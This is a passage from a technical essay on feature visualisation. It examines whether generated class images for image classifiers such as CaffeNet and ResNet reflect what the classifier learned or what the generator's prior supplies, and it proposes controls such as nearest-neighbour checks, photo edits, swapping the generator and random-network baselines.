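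The check relies on someone's impression of a row of pictures. A numerical version, which is not in the paper, would measure how far each class image and each validation photograph of the class is from its nearest training photograph. It would be suspicious if the class images were consistently much closer to the training set than the validation photographs were. Finding them further away would be weaker evidence, because that might only reflect their artificial look.

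A generator that copies none of its training images may still have learned from them that cardoons usually appear against green backgrounds. The nearest-neighbour check rules out copying, the crudest way for a prior to produce a match, but it doesn't rule out a match from this learned association.

### Cherry-picking

Suppose one in five generated images of a class happens to look like the real ones. Someone who generates ten and publishes the best then has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of showing a good match. Researchers can make this kind of selection when they choose images, classes or settings.

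Hand-picking images does little harm if readers can see the rest. For the class "volcano", Nguyen and colleagues generated 2,000 Plug and Play images and discarded those with a class probability below 0.97. They published a random 400 of the remaining images, with a hand-picked selection underneath. They also published one unselected image for each of 120 random classes. The 0.97 filter is a bigger problem than the hand-picking because it applied only to the synthetic images. A random set of real volcano images would include some to which the classifier gave a lower probability.

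The choice of settings is harder to spot. For one figure with six visualisations, Geirhos and colleagues stopped the searches after 512, 512, 512, 6, 32 and 6 steps. They say they used the values that "visually looked best", and that there is no principled way to choose. For the three short runs, searching longer gave similar but oversaturated images.

In their case the choice hardly matters. They used the short runs to visualise a network that they had altered to display pictures such as the *Mona Lisa*, and one convincing example is enough to prove that this can be done. But a claim that class images normally resemble photographs needs typical examples. The best-looking image is often the one most like a photograph, so choosing the stopping point by eye biases the comparison towards a match. Nguyen and colleagues also chose their DGN-AM settings for the best-looking images, which raises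 the same problem.

An essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems, also titled *Feature Visualization*, describes this as tuning at two levels. The program adjusts the image to raise the score, and researchers adjust the program until its images make sense to them. The essay likens this to trying one statistical analysis after another until a result is significant, and says the field has no culture of pre-registration, in which researchers commit to a procedure before seeing the results. According to the essay, tuned images are still useful as a source of hypotheses but can't confirm any. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend using feature visualisation for exploration, not confirmation, and always combining it with real images, though they warn that even the combination may be unreliable.

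Some tuning is unavoidable, because a search without a prior mostly produces noise and someone has to set the prior's strength. But researchers can tune on classes other than the ones they use as evidence.

### A procedure

The steps below combine published practice with inferences from the problems above.

1. Decide which question the comparison should answer, and choose the real images to suit it. It is safer to use at least two kinds, such as top-activating and random, as in the cardoon figure.
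2. Fix the random seeds, the number of steps, the strength of the prior and any filters in advance. Geirhos and colleagues used a fixed seed to draw ten classes and made ten visualisations of each, and the essay supports fixing the whole procedure before testing a hypothesis. Tuning on one group of classes and comparing on another is an inference.
3. Generate several images per class and show every one, including the failures. The two sets of 120 random images by Nguyen and colleagues are the closest precedents. How many to generate is an inference from probability. If a feature appears in a fraction f of images, then n images all miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A feature found in one image in ten will be missing from a panel of nine 39% of the time, but from a panel of 30 only 4% of the time.
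4. Treat both sets alike, with the same size, the same crop and the same filter on class probability. This step is an inference.
5. Look up the nearest real neighbours of every class image, in pixels and in activations, as Nguyen and colleagues did for DGN-AM.
6. List the features that appear in one set and not in the other, and count how often each appears. This step is also an inference.
7. Ask someone who doesn't know the classes to match the class images to the real ones. This is an inference too.

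The DGN-AM paper has an example of what the list in step 6 can reveal. One hidden unit in a scene classifier responded to television screens, according to people who had labelled the relevant regions of real photographs. The DGN-AM images suggested that it also responded to people on television. A feature that appears only in the synthetic images is best treated as a prediction, which can be tested by finding photographs that contain the feature and checking whether the unit responds, much as Olah and colleagues did with the fur texture.

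For the matching test, the person could receive five sets of class images and five sets of photographs, shuffled and unnamed. Guessing gets one pair right on average, at least three right about 9% of the time, and all five right once in 120 attempts, so three correct pairs from one person is weak evidence. The classes need to be similar, such as five breeds of terrier, because very different classes, such as cardoons and fire engines, are too easy to tell apart. The person should also try to match photographs to other photographs of the same classes. Someone who can't do that won't be able to match the class images either, however good the images are. More controlled experiments have people predict how strongly a unit will respond to new photographs.

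If every search used the same generator and settings and differed only in its class unit, a success rate well above chance means that the units made the sets distinguishable. But a slight influence from a unit may be enough for the generator to produce a complete terrier, including its whiskers. A correct match doesn't show which of those details the classifier responds to.

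## What it means when generated and real images differ

Comparing generated images of a class with photographs shows how they differ, but not why. Under the formula q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z, a difference can have three causes. The classifier's score s may increase when a feature is present, or may not respond to it. The prior p may add the feature, or be unable to produce it. And the search may return the peak of q, which can look unlike a typical sample from q even if s and p are both accurate. The table lists possible explanations for the most common differences.

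| Difference | If the classifier is responsible | If the prior or the search is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Class images all look alike | The unit responds to only one kind of photograph | Every search climbs to the same peak |
| Parts without a whole, such as fur without a dog | The unit responds to the parts wherever they are | The method can't coordinate distant parts of an image |
| Repeated patterns | Each extra copy raises the score | The prior doesn't penalise repetition |
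| Odd colours | The unit responds to colours that are rare in photographs | The gradient or the prior leaves artefacts |
| Added objects or surroundings | The unit treats them as evidence for the class | The generator learned that they go together |
| Missing content | The unit ignores it | The generator can't draw it |

### The peak and the typical image

A search for the peak of q returns a single image, so it can't show the variety within the class, however much of it the classifier has learned. That image can also be unlike a typical draw, just as the flat grey square was unlike typical random noise. Zhou and colleagues call this a "typical-set mismatch", and it can be extreme in a space with many dimensions.

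A typical draw from a distribution can be far from the distribution's peak. Suppose a code has 4,096 numbers, as in DGN-AM, and each is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable code is all zeros, but a random code is about √4096 = 64 away from it, and nearly all codes are between 62 and 66 away.

The effect on a class image depends on whether the features of the class can appear together. Suppose there are 20 independent features, each present in 30% of photographs, and each adds 1 to the logit. A typical photograph has six of them, but the logit peaks when all 20 are present, which would happen in about one photograph in 29 billion. The class image would then be overloaded with features, even though the classifier uses all of them.

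Other features are hard to fit in the same image, such as a close-up of a dog's face and a view of its whole body. If the best close-up has a logit of 20.1 and the best full view has 20.0, a perfect search returns the close-up every time. Draws from q, with β = 1 and a prior that favours neither, would be about 52% close-ups and 48% full views. So a tiny difference in logits can make the classifier look completely insensitive to the dog's body.

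### Missing variety

When class images all look alike, as DGN-AM's cardoons did, we can start the search from different places and see whether it still reaches the same picture. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, take their starting points from real photographs. They call the different kinds of image that excite a unit its facets. For example, a "grocery store" unit should respond both to rows of produce and to a shopfront. Their method works as follows for each class:

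1. Run the training photographs of the class through the classifier and record the activations in its last hidden layer.
2. Compress each photograph's activations from 4,096 numbers to 50 and then to two, which gives a map on which similar photographs lie close together.
3. Divide the map into clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster into one blurry image.
5. Run activation maximisation from each blurry image instead of from noise.

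Gradient ascent tends to climb to a nearby peak, so different starting images can lead to different facets. Colours and layout were also found to become more coherent. A search that starts from noise may mix several facets, for example by putting pieces of produce and a shopfront in the same picture.

If several starts lead to clearly different images with similarly high scores, the unit has more than one peak, and a single search was showing only one of them. However, the starting image acts as a kind of prior. It already contains the colours and rough layout of real photographs, and the search may leave some of that in place because it has little effect on the unit's score. Researchers can check for this by starting from the same blurry image and maximising an unrelated class. Anything that remains in both results probably came from the starting image. Researchers also choose the number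 of clusters, and the clustering step will divide a class into that many groups even if its photographs are all of one kind.

Nguyen and colleagues found another way to reach hidden facets while working on DGN-AM, which was to excite two units at once. They searched for the code y that maximises

h₁ + h₂ − λ‖y‖ − γ|h₁ − h₂|

where h₁ and h₂ are the responses of the two units. The last term keeps the responses similar, because without it one unit often dominated the search and the other left no trace in the picture. Combining "prison" with "candles" produced the outside of a prison at night. Combining "American lobster" with "candles" produced people eating a lobster from a plate. The researchers interpret these as facets that a search on one unit had missed. But darkness also suits candles, so the night scene may be a compromise between two units. We could check by measuring how strongly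 it excites the prison unit compared with an ordinary prison image.

### Fur without a dog

Many DGN-AM images of dog classes show patches of fur, while images of other classes show a whole object in a standard view. Nguyen and colleagues call the second kind canonical. They suspected that the training photographs explained the difference, so they counted how many in several classes were canonical.

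The shares were low in five classes whose class images did not look canonical:

- school bus: 2%
- tabby cat: 3%
- Irish terrier: 4%
- hartebeest: 6%
- cup: 18%

Among classes with canonical class images, the share of canonical photographs was 31% for table lamps and 49% for bramblings, a kind of finch. But it was only 19% for joysticks, almost the same as for cups, so this share can't be the whole explanation.

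The researchers then tested whether changing the classes would change the generated images. They split each of the five classes in two, with the canonical photographs in one new class and the rest in the other, and trained a new network on the resulting 1,005 classes. They generated nine images for each new unit and compared them with nine random training photographs of its class. The units trained on canonical photographs now produced canonical images.

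The experiment shows that the generator and the search could draw these objects whole. Without this result, the patches of fur might only reflect a weakness of DGN-AM. The experiment also involved few photographs. If the school bus class had about 1,300, the canonical group in the split had only about 26.

Nguyen and colleagues also conclude that when a unit's class images aren't canonical, the unit has probably learned a diverse set of features. The experiment gives weaker support for this, because splitting a class changes what the network has to learn. The new unit must distinguish whole Irish terriers from close-ups, so the layout of the dog becomes essential. The original unit only had to distinguish Irish terriers from other classes. It might still have responded strongly to whole terriers, just slightly less than to fur, and searching only for the image that activates it most would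 not have shown this. Comparing the original unit's logits on canonical photographs and close-ups would be a more direct test.

The researchers could also have split off an equally small group of school bus photographs at random as a control, to check that the canonical images came from the kind of photograph and not from having a small, separate class. The evidence covers only five classes in one new network, and people judged by eye what counted as canonical.

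Other methods leave out structure for other reasons. VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, sorts the activations in each channel (a grid of units that detect the same feature in different places) by size, then matches them to the sorted activations of photographs. Sorting discards the activations' positions, so an image can match the photographs even if its parts are in the wrong places. Görgün and colleagues attribute the lost detail and unrealistic structure in their images of a Persian cat and a husky to this matching.

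But a generated image may lack a part because the classifier doesn't use it. The same researchers generated two images of the class "agaric", a mushroom with gills. For one, they weighted each activation by its relevance, meaning its estimated contribution to the class score. This image showed little besides the cap and the colour of its spore print. They conclude that the classifier uses only those features, whereas people also look at parts such as the stem. The unweighted image is easier to recognise, but they consider it less faithful to the classifier's reasoning. Their conclusion depends on the relevance estimates being right, which could be tested by removing the stem from real photographs.

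### Repeated patterns and odd colours

Some repetition follows directly from how a classifier adds up evidence. In ResNet-50 and many similar networks, the last step before the logits averages each channel over all positions in the image:

z_c = b_c + Σ_k w_ck · (1/n) Σ_i a_ki

Here a_ki is the activation of channel k at position i, n is the number of positions, w_ck is the weight that connects channel k to class c, and b_c is a constant. A second patch of tiger stripes can therefore add about as much to the "tiger" logit as the first. Photographs usually contain one tiger because of how people take them, which the formula doesn't account for. Repeated stripes therefore correctly show what excites the unit most, but they are a poor guide to typical photographs.

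VITAL suppresses repetition because an image covered in copies has more high activations in some channels than the reference photographs do. This makes the image easier to read. But the reference photographs now determine the amount of repetition, so we can no longer tell from the image whether more copies would have activated the unit more strongly.

The scores a classifier gives to other classes can help interpret strange patterns and colours in a generated image. Görgün and colleagues showed ResNet-50 a tiger image made with MACO. The classifier gave "tiger" a probability of 58% and "apiary", a place where people keep beehives, 16%. It labelled MACO's image of a Maltese dog "silky terrier" (41%), with "coral reef" second at 20%. For real photographs of the two classes, the second-highest scores went to "tiger cat" and "Lhasa", another small dog, which are reasonable confusions.

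A pattern that raises the score for "apiary" as well as "tiger" is weak evidence of what the network learned about tigers in particular. The pattern may still excite the tiger unit, so this check can't show that it is merely an artefact.

### Content the generator can't draw

Nguyen and colleagues compared DGN-AM's images of CaffeNet's hidden units with images from their multifaceted method and found that DGN-AM produced poor animal faces. The two methods' images often showed the same feature for a given unit. Because both methods visualised the same units, the poor faces must have come from the generator or the search.

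Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, examined such gaps in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. To compare 10,000 generated images with 10,000 photographs, they used a program that labels every pixel with one of 336 kinds of object. A generator of church scenes produced too few people, cars and fences. StyleGAN, the best of three bedroom generators, produced about the right amount of bed and curtain but too few doors, wardrobes and people.

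They also summarised each generator's errors as a distance between the two sets of object counts. The distance was 22.6 for StyleGAN, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 428.4 for WGAN-GP. Two random sets of real bedroom photographs were 5.57 apart, so chance can't explain the generators' larger distances.

A shortage of people in generated images could mean that the generator can draw them but rarely does. That would be less of a problem for class images, since a search might still find the rare codes that produce people. Bau and colleagues therefore tested whether Progressive GAN could reproduce particular photographs. Searching for the right code didn't work well on this 15-layer network, so they skipped its first few layers and searched for activations to feed into the rest. The later layers can produce every image that the whole generator can, and possibly more, so if they can't produce an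 image, neither can the whole generator.

The method reconstructed the generator's own images with an accuracy above 99%, so a bad reconstruction of a photograph was probably caused by the generator. When the researchers reconstructed photographs that contained people, large human figures disappeared instead of becoming blurred or distorted, and the rest of the scene continued as if nobody had been there. The generator could also substitute something familiar. For example, a bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white cloth into something like a bed with a white sheet.

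Omissions like these can't be seen in a class image. Suppose a classifier relies on the hand that holds a cup, and the generator can't draw hands. The class images will show clean, realistic cups, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores hands. More training photographs may not solve the problem. Bau and colleagues note that their church generator left out people, even though people were more common in the training photographs than some things it did draw, such as fountains.

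Newer generators also misrepresent some concepts. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares how often concepts appear in natural images and in images from four popular models. It finds suppressed concepts, which appear too rarely in the generated images, and exaggerated ones, which appear too often. An exaggerated concept could show up in a class image as an extra object that comes from the generator, not the classifier.

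We can check whether DGN-AM's generator is able to draw faces by feeding it the sixth-layer activations from a real photograph of a face, although the original paper doesn't include this test. If a good face comes out, the generator can draw faces, and their absence from the generated images of the class needs another explanation. If not, either the generator can't draw the face or the sixth layer has already lost the information needed to draw it.

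### Added objects and surroundings

The best-known example of added content is in *Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They used a classifier to generate images of dumbbells, and the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Their prior only made the images share simple statistics with photographs, such as similar colours in neighbouring pixels. It couldn't have added an arm, so the arms are good evidence that the dumbbell unit responded to arms.

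The post doesn't report how many training photographs contained arms, or how well the classifier recognised dumbbells without arms. The unit could respond to arms and still recognise a dumbbell on a rack.

The example also shows a limit of comparing class images with training photographs. If nearly all the photographs of dumbbells include an arm, class images with arms match them, even though an arm is not part of a dumbbell. Someone who checked the class images only against random training photographs might find nothing wrong, so it helps to add photographs that show the object alone or in unusual places.

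Görgün and colleagues describe a similar case with pineapples. They picked the three channels in ResNet-50's last hidden layer that contributed most to the pineapple class. VITAL's images of these channels showed groups of fruit, as many of the training photographs do, and they took this as a sign of overfitting. The evidence is weaker than for the dumbbells. VITAL matches each channel's image to the patches of training photographs that activate the channel most, so the groups could come from those patches. The relevance weights should reduce this problem, but only if they are accurate. "Overfitting" may also be too strong a word. If new photographs of pineapples usually show groups as well, associating pineapples with groups would help the classifier on those photographs and cause errors mainly on single pineapples.

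*Probing the Probes* provides a better-controlled comparison, using the same network and search to generate images for two kinds of concept direction. A concept direction is a weighted combination of one layer's activations that indicates a concept such as "boat". The researchers found the first kind by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate 50 images that contained the concept from 50 that didn't. They found the second kind using masks that marked where the object was, so that the direction had to respond in the right place.

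The images generated with directions trained on whole images contained more background. Boats had more water around them, cars had more road, and horses had more grass or hay. Since only the directions differed, the extra background must have come from them and not from the prior. This is close to the ideal test of faithfulness, which compares images for two classifiers that differ only in whether they use the background.

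The researchers also trained probes without any examples of the concept, using as positives the images that the first probe had mistaken for it, such as street scenes without a car. On average over 148 concepts, these probes still detected the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. When they subtracted the shared part of the two "car" directions from the ordinary one, roads and plants became much less prominent in the generated image.

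These results are about concepts in a hidden layer, but class units probably have the same weakness. A class unit is also a weighted combination of activations, and its training labels also apply to whole images. It learns from far more than 50 photographs, which should make some accidental associations less likely. The extra photographs wouldn't help with water around boats, because most photographs of boats contain water.

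### Changing the feature in real photographs

The most direct way to test whether a classifier uses a suspect feature is to change that feature in real data and measure the classifier's response. Nguyen and colleagues did this with a network that assigns videos to 101 human activities. They generated 160-frame videos in which the frames did not follow smoothly from one another, as they do in real footage. This could have been a fault of the method, but when they shuffled the frames of a real video, the network's decision hardly changed. The network made little use of frame order, so the jumps in the generated videos were faithful.

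For a still image, the test is to remove the feature from photographs that have it, add it to photographs that don't, and record the average change in the logit. Editing can itself disturb a classifier, for example by leaving unnatural edges. Each edit therefore needs a control that changes the same area but keeps the feature as it was. The numbers in this table are invented, and they concern a classifier whose "lawn mower" images contain grass:

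| Photographs | Edit | Average "lawn mower" logit |
|---|---|---|
| Mowers on lawns | None | 14.0 |
| Mowers on lawns | Grass replaced with other grass | 13.6 |
| Mowers on lawns | Grass replaced with gravel | 11.5 |
| Mowers in garages | None | 11.0 |
| Mowers in garages | Concrete replaced with other concrete | 10.8 |
| Mowers in garages | Concrete replaced with grass | 12.8 |

In the controls, editing alone lowers the logit by 0.4 on lawns and 0.2 in garages. Compared with the controls, removing grass lowers the logit by 2.1 and adding it raises the logit by 2.0. The classifier responds to grass, so the grass in the class images is at least partly faithful. If the logit with gravel had been 13.5 instead of 11.5, the grass would more likely have come from the prior.

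As with the antelopes on grassland, the effect on the decision depends on which class "lawn mower" is compared with. If removing the grass leaves the "sofa" logit unchanged, the odds of "lawn mower" against "sofa" fall by a factor of e^2.1, or about 8. If removing the grass also lowers the "tractor" logit by 1.5, the odds of "lawn mower" against "tractor" fall by a factor of only e^0.6, or about 1.8.

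The same approach works for content that is missing from generated class images. If generated images of dogs show fur but no legs, we can remove the legs from photographs of dogs. A large fall in the logit would mean the unit uses legs and the search or the prior left them out. If the logit stays the same, the omission is probably faithful. For missing structure, we can cut photographs into tiles and rearrange them, which keeps most of the fur but breaks up the dog's shape.

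A single edit may leave several explanations open. Replacing a lawn with gravel removes both the green colour and the grass texture, so it would help to try green carpet and dry, yellow grass too. A feature may also matter only in difficult photographs. For example, grass might affect the classifier's output only when the mower is small or half hidden, and an average over easy photographs would miss this.

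Editing can also test only the features that someone already suspects. *Probing the Probes* reports that directions for "building" often responded to the upper corners of an image, possibly as a way of detecting sky. The researchers found this by mapping which regions of a photograph mattered to the probe, and they note that other visualisation methods don't easily reveal it. Someone working only from generated images would probably not have thought to edit the corners.

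## Telling the generator's contribution from the classifier's

Another kind of experiment changes how we generate the class images, rather than changing the photographs. We can keep the generator fixed and change the classifier, or the reverse, and see which details of the images change.

### The lawn-mower argument

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues argued that grass in a class image for "lawn mower" should make us more confident that the unit uses grass. The argument seems to have three premises:

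1. A photograph contains whatever was in front of the camera, so grass in a photograph is no evidence about the classifier.
2. An image synthesised from scratch starts with no content, so something in the procedure must have added the grass.
3. Only the search for a high score could have added it.

The third premise is doubtful for DGN-AM, whose generator may have learned from photographs that mowers stand on lawns. To see how much this matters, suppose a generator draws four kinds of image with the probabilities in the second column below. If the classifier accepts an image, the search multiplies that image's probability by 1,000, which corresponds to exp(βs) in the formula for q. One classifier accepts any mower, and the other accepts only mowers on grass.

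| Image | Prior | Weight if any mower will do | Weight if grass is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mower on grass | 0.009 | 9 | 9 |
| Mower without grass | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Grass alone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Total | 1 | 10.99 | 9.991 |

With the first classifier, (9 + 0.2) / 10.99, or about 84%, of the images show grass. With the second, the share is (9 + 0.2) / 9.991, or about 92%. The two sets of images would look much the same, even though one classifier ignores grass and the other depends on it.

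Comparing the two sets of class images with real photographs wouldn't show whether the grass came from the generator or the classifier. If the generator has learned the data well, about nine in ten real photographs of mowers also show grass, so both sets would match them.

Nguyen and colleagues claimed only that grass should make us "more confident", and the example supports this. One class image with grass multiplies the odds that the classifier requires grass by 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1. Someone who was 50% confident beforehand would become 52% confident, and ten such images in a row would raise that to 72%.

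An image of a mower without grass would be far more informative. Such images make up 9% of the first classifier's output and 0.01% of the second's, so each one is about 900 times as likely under the first classifier as under the second. The first classifier would have a 94% chance of producing at least one in 30 independent draws, so it is worth generating many images and looking for these exceptions.

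But this depends on drawing images at random from q, whereas DGN-AM searches for the peak. Mowers on grass have the largest weight for both classifiers, so a peak search would probably return a mower on grass every time. It also depends on the generator being able to draw a mower without grass. If the generator drew such images a hundred times less often, 30 draws would probably contain none, whichever classifier we used.

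### Changing what the classifier learned

Nguyen and colleagues tested directly whether their images reflect the classifier or the generator. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's design, each to distinguish 2,000 classes. The first 1,000 were the ordinary ImageNet classes. The other 1,000 contained ImageNet photographs that the researchers had altered, in a different way for each network:

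- They cut each photograph into quarters and put the quarters back in random order.
- They swapped the colour channels, so that red, green and blue became blue, red and green. A green lawn turns blue.
- They blurred each photograph with a Gaussian blur of radius 3, which removes fine detail.

They then used DGN-AM to make class images for both halves of each network. The generator was the same throughout and had been trained only on unaltered photographs.

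The generated images reflected the alterations to the training photographs. Units trained on ordinary photographs mostly gave coherent objects with realistic colours and sharp detail. Units trained on cut-up photographs gave cut-up objects, and those trained on photographs with swapped colours gave images in the swapped colours. Images for the blurred classes often lacked sharp texture, and the "cardoon", for example, lost its fine details. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the generator's prior isn't so strong that it always produces beautiful images.

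This is good evidence against the serious objection that the generator makes everything look like a normal photograph. If it did, both halves of each network would have produced whole, sharp objects in natural colours. The generator, the search and the network were the same for both halves, so the difference must have come from what the units had learned.

The design probably exaggerates the classifier's influence, though, as did the experiment that split the school bus and terrier classes, and for the same reason. Altered and ordinary cardoons were separate classes, so each network had to learn to detect the alteration. A normal ImageNet classifier may depend much less on whether an object is whole. Training a network only on cut-up photographs would be informative. If its class images still showed whole objects, the generator would be repairing them.

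The experiment also doesn't settle the question about grass. The researchers altered every photograph in a class in the same way, and none of the alterations separated objects from their surroundings. Blurring a photograph of a mower or cutting it into quarters, for example, leaves the grass in the picture with the mower. All the networks, like the generator, could therefore learn that grass accompanies mowers.

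The colour-swapped network comes closest to testing context, because the generator's training images included no mower on a blue lawn. But a blue lawn in a class image would still be ambiguous. The unit might respond to the blue lawn, or it might respond to the mower's strange colours while the generator tinted the whole picture to match.

To test whether the grass comes from the classifier, we need classifiers that differ in whether they use it. We could train one on ordinary photographs and another on mowers pasted onto random backgrounds, then generate images for both with the same generator. If the first classifier relies on grass, the images for the second should show more mowers without it. If the generator rarely produces such mowers, we would need many images to see the difference.

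Another option is to plant a false association in a classifier and check whether the class images reveal it. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) compared interpretability tools using 12 trojans, hidden responses deliberately added to a network. One trojan was meant to make the classifier label photographs containing a fork as "cicada", and it worked 30.8% of the time. The researchers chose natural triggers, such as the fork, that were not ImageNet classes.

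A generator has no obvious reason to draw forks with cicadas, so a fork in the class image for "cicada" would be strong evidence that the method can show context the classifier uses. A missing fork would be harder to interpret. The generator might be unable to draw one, or the unit might respond more strongly to a cicada than to a fork, so that a search for the strongest response never reaches the fork.

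The DGN-AM paper generated class images from copies of CaffeNet saved every 10,000 training steps. Early images for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean. By about 300,000 steps, they showed the clothing itself. The generator never changed, so the ocean must have disappeared because the classifier changed.

Even so, the early unit might have responded to bare skin rather than to the ocean, and the generator might have added the ocean because it often appears with bare skin in photographs. When the unit later responded more strongly to the trunks, the generator would have been less likely to draw the ocean. Changing the classifier shows which details depend on it, but a detail can depend on it indirectly, through something else that the classifier responds to.

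Image quality also depends partly on the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues trained one copy of CaffeNet on 10% of ImageNet and another on 25%. Both memorised their training images and reached validation accuracies of only 20.2% and 31.5%. With the same generator, both still gave recognisable class images, though worse ones than the normally trained network gave. The generator may therefore need only rough guidance from the classifier to produce a recognisable object.

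Some direct evidence indicates that the generator can repair rough guidance. In the Plug and Play paper, Nguyen and colleagues added random noise to the codes of real photographs and found their generator robust to noise up to 20% of the average activation. They think it may map unrealistic codes back to realistic images. That would help it produce good pictures, but it would also hide differences between a classifier that has learned an object well and one that has learned it vaguely.

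The same team also replaced the ImageNet classifier with one trained to recognise 205 types of scene. The generator, still trained only on ImageNet, produced images of alleys and hotel rooms. So the classifier determines much of what appears in the image, even for classes the generator wasn't trained on. But when they guided the generator with a captioning network, it failed to produce good images of "people" and "giraffe", neither of which is a class in its training set.

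### Changing the generator

In the reverse experiment, we keep the classifier and change the generator. Suppose, in the lawn-mower example, that a second generator draws mowers with and without grass equally often, with a probability of 0.005 each. Grass now appears in 47% of images with the classifier that accepts any mower and in 87% with the one that requires grass. With the first generator, the figures were 84% and 92%, so the difference between the classifiers is now much easier to see.

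If changing only the generator reduced grass from 84% to 47%, much of the grass would have come from the first generator. If the share hardly changed, the classifier would be the more likely source, provided that the two generators had learned different associations. Two generators trained on ImageNet have probably both learned to associate mowers with lawns, so similar results from both would be weak evidence that the grass came from the classifier.

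Nguyen and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they visualised CaffeNet with four generators, each trained on a different layer. The classifier was the same each time, so the repeated fragments that appeared with convolutional codes had to come from the generators or from the search through their codes. The number of robins in a class image may therefore depend on the generator, although the cut-up photographs show that the classifier can also influence the arrangement.

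Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, compared two very different generators more systematically. They searched for images that excited neurons in the visual areas of macaque brains. For each neuron, or small group of neurons, they ran one search with DeePSim, the kind of generator used in DGN-AM, and another with BigGAN. DeePSim tends to produce textures and fragments, while BigGAN produces photorealistic objects but is worse at reconstructing arbitrary photographs.

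At one site, the DeePSim search ended with a brown curved surface, and the BigGAN search ended with a bird-like creature on grass. The two images excited the site about equally, and both contained a similar curved edge, which formed the creature's neck in the BigGAN image. This suggests that the site responded to the edge and that BigGAN supplied the rest. Someone who had seen only the BigGAN image might have concluded that the site responded to birds or to grass.

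Across 154 pairs of searches, the average similarity, measured with a robust ResNet-50, was 0.414 for images made for the same site and 0.397 for images made for different sites. The difference is statistically significant but small, about a fifth of the typical spread between pairs. The generator evidently has a large effect on the whole picture, while the common features are local.

These were neurons rather than class units, but Wang and Ponce found the same pattern when they ran both searches on hidden units of artificial networks. They also found that DeePSim images, though less realistic than BigGAN images, activated units more strongly in every layer they tested, including the final classification layer.

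The effect of a mismatch between generator and classifier is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues used their CaffeNet-based generator to visualise GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet. Both classify ImageNet images accurately, and their five highest-scoring classes included the correct label for 88.9% and 93.3% of images respectively. But the class images looked worse for both networks than for CaffeNet, and worst for ResNet, whose design differs more from CaffeNet's than GoogLeNet's does.

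One explanation is that the generator suits CaffeNet because it was trained to generate images from CaffeNet's activations. Codes that produce good images for CaffeNet may work poorly for a different network. The scene classifier's results fit this explanation, since it had almost the same design as CaffeNet and gave good class images despite being trained on different data.

Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that the gradient might deteriorate as it passes back through a deeper network. That would make good codes harder to find, even with a well-matched generator. A third possibility, which they don't discuss, is that the deeper networks really respond to less coherent images. ResNet is more accurate, so it probably didn't learn less about the classes, but an accurate classifier doesn't have to respond most strongly to whole objects.

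We could test the first explanation by training a new generator on ResNet's activations, which the researchers avoided because of the resources it would take. If the images improved, the original generator was probably limiting their quality. Until someone does this, the quality of DGN-AM images is a poor basis for comparing what different architectures have learned.

### Running the generator without the classifier

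A simpler control is to remove the classifier and examine the images the generator produces without it. In the formula for q, this means setting β to zero. The control is difficult to run with DGN-AM, because there is no natural way to sample random codes for its generator. It is easier to approximate with Plug and Play, which has a learned prior over codes.

Nguyen and colleagues came close to running the generator without the classifier when they raised the weight of the prior until Plug and Play produced generic images instead of planetariums. Features common in these generic images, such as a particular palette or a centred object, are poor evidence about any one class unit.

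The control can mislead if we choose the wrong comparison. In the lawn-mower example, the first classifier doesn't respond to grass, yet grass appears in 84% of the class images and only 20.9% of the images the generator produces alone. The share is higher in the class images because the classifier steers the generator towards mowers, and 90% of the generator's mowers come with grass. Comparing the two percentages would therefore wrongly attribute the extra grass to the classifier. We should instead compare the class images with mower images that the generator produces alone. People could pick these out without using the classifier, but if only 1% of the images show mowers, finding 50 would mean looking through about 5,000.

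A related baseline replaces the trained classifier with a randomly initialised one. If the class images stay the same, they can't depend on what the classifier learned. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) applied this check to a method that alters a photograph to increase a chosen logit. The researchers altered a photograph of a junco, a small bird, towards each of the four classes with the highest logits. They then randomised the network's layers cumulatively, starting from the top.

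With the trained network, the method changed the photograph towards the chosen bird. With some layers randomised, it changed the photograph towards seemingly random targets. With more layers randomised, it left the photograph unchanged, because the term that kept the image close to the original now outweighed the signal from the network. The method passed the check, but the last result shows that randomising a classifier can also change the balance between the score and the prior, so a fair baseline may need a different weight for the prior.

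Networks with random weights can also contain units that prefer a particular category. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) found an average of 250 units in the last convolutional layer of untrained AlexNets that responded more to faces than to other objects. They used a generator trained on ImageNet to find the images that excited these units most, and obtained face-like pictures. Units that preferred another category, such as flowers, gave pictures of that category.

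Baek and colleagues also built images without a generator, by adding up random bright and dark blobs, each weighted by how strongly it excited the unit. These images had face-like layouts too, so some of the preference for such layouts came from the random network itself. The generator, which had been trained on photographs when the network had not, may still have made its images look more realistic.

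*A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (He, 2016) shows that untrained networks can be used to reconstruct photographs and to synthesise textures almost indistinguishable from natural ones, so some of what looks like learned knowledge can come from a network's architecture. Using several random networks as baselines would be safer. Features that appear with all of them probably come from the generator or the shared architecture, while features that appear with only one probably reflect that network's particular weights.

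Even a good random baseline wouldn't show whether the mower's grass came from the generator or the classifier. A random network has no unit for mowers, so it can't be used to test whether the generator adds a lawn to them. The baseline can reveal the generator's general tendencies, such as producing sharp textures, but not those that depend on the class.

### Class images without a generator

The most direct way to rule out a generator's influence is to make the visualisations without one. For ordinary classifiers, this usually either produces fooling images or requires hand-made priors. It works much better for adversarially robust classifiers, which are trained to classify images correctly even after small changes designed to mislead them.

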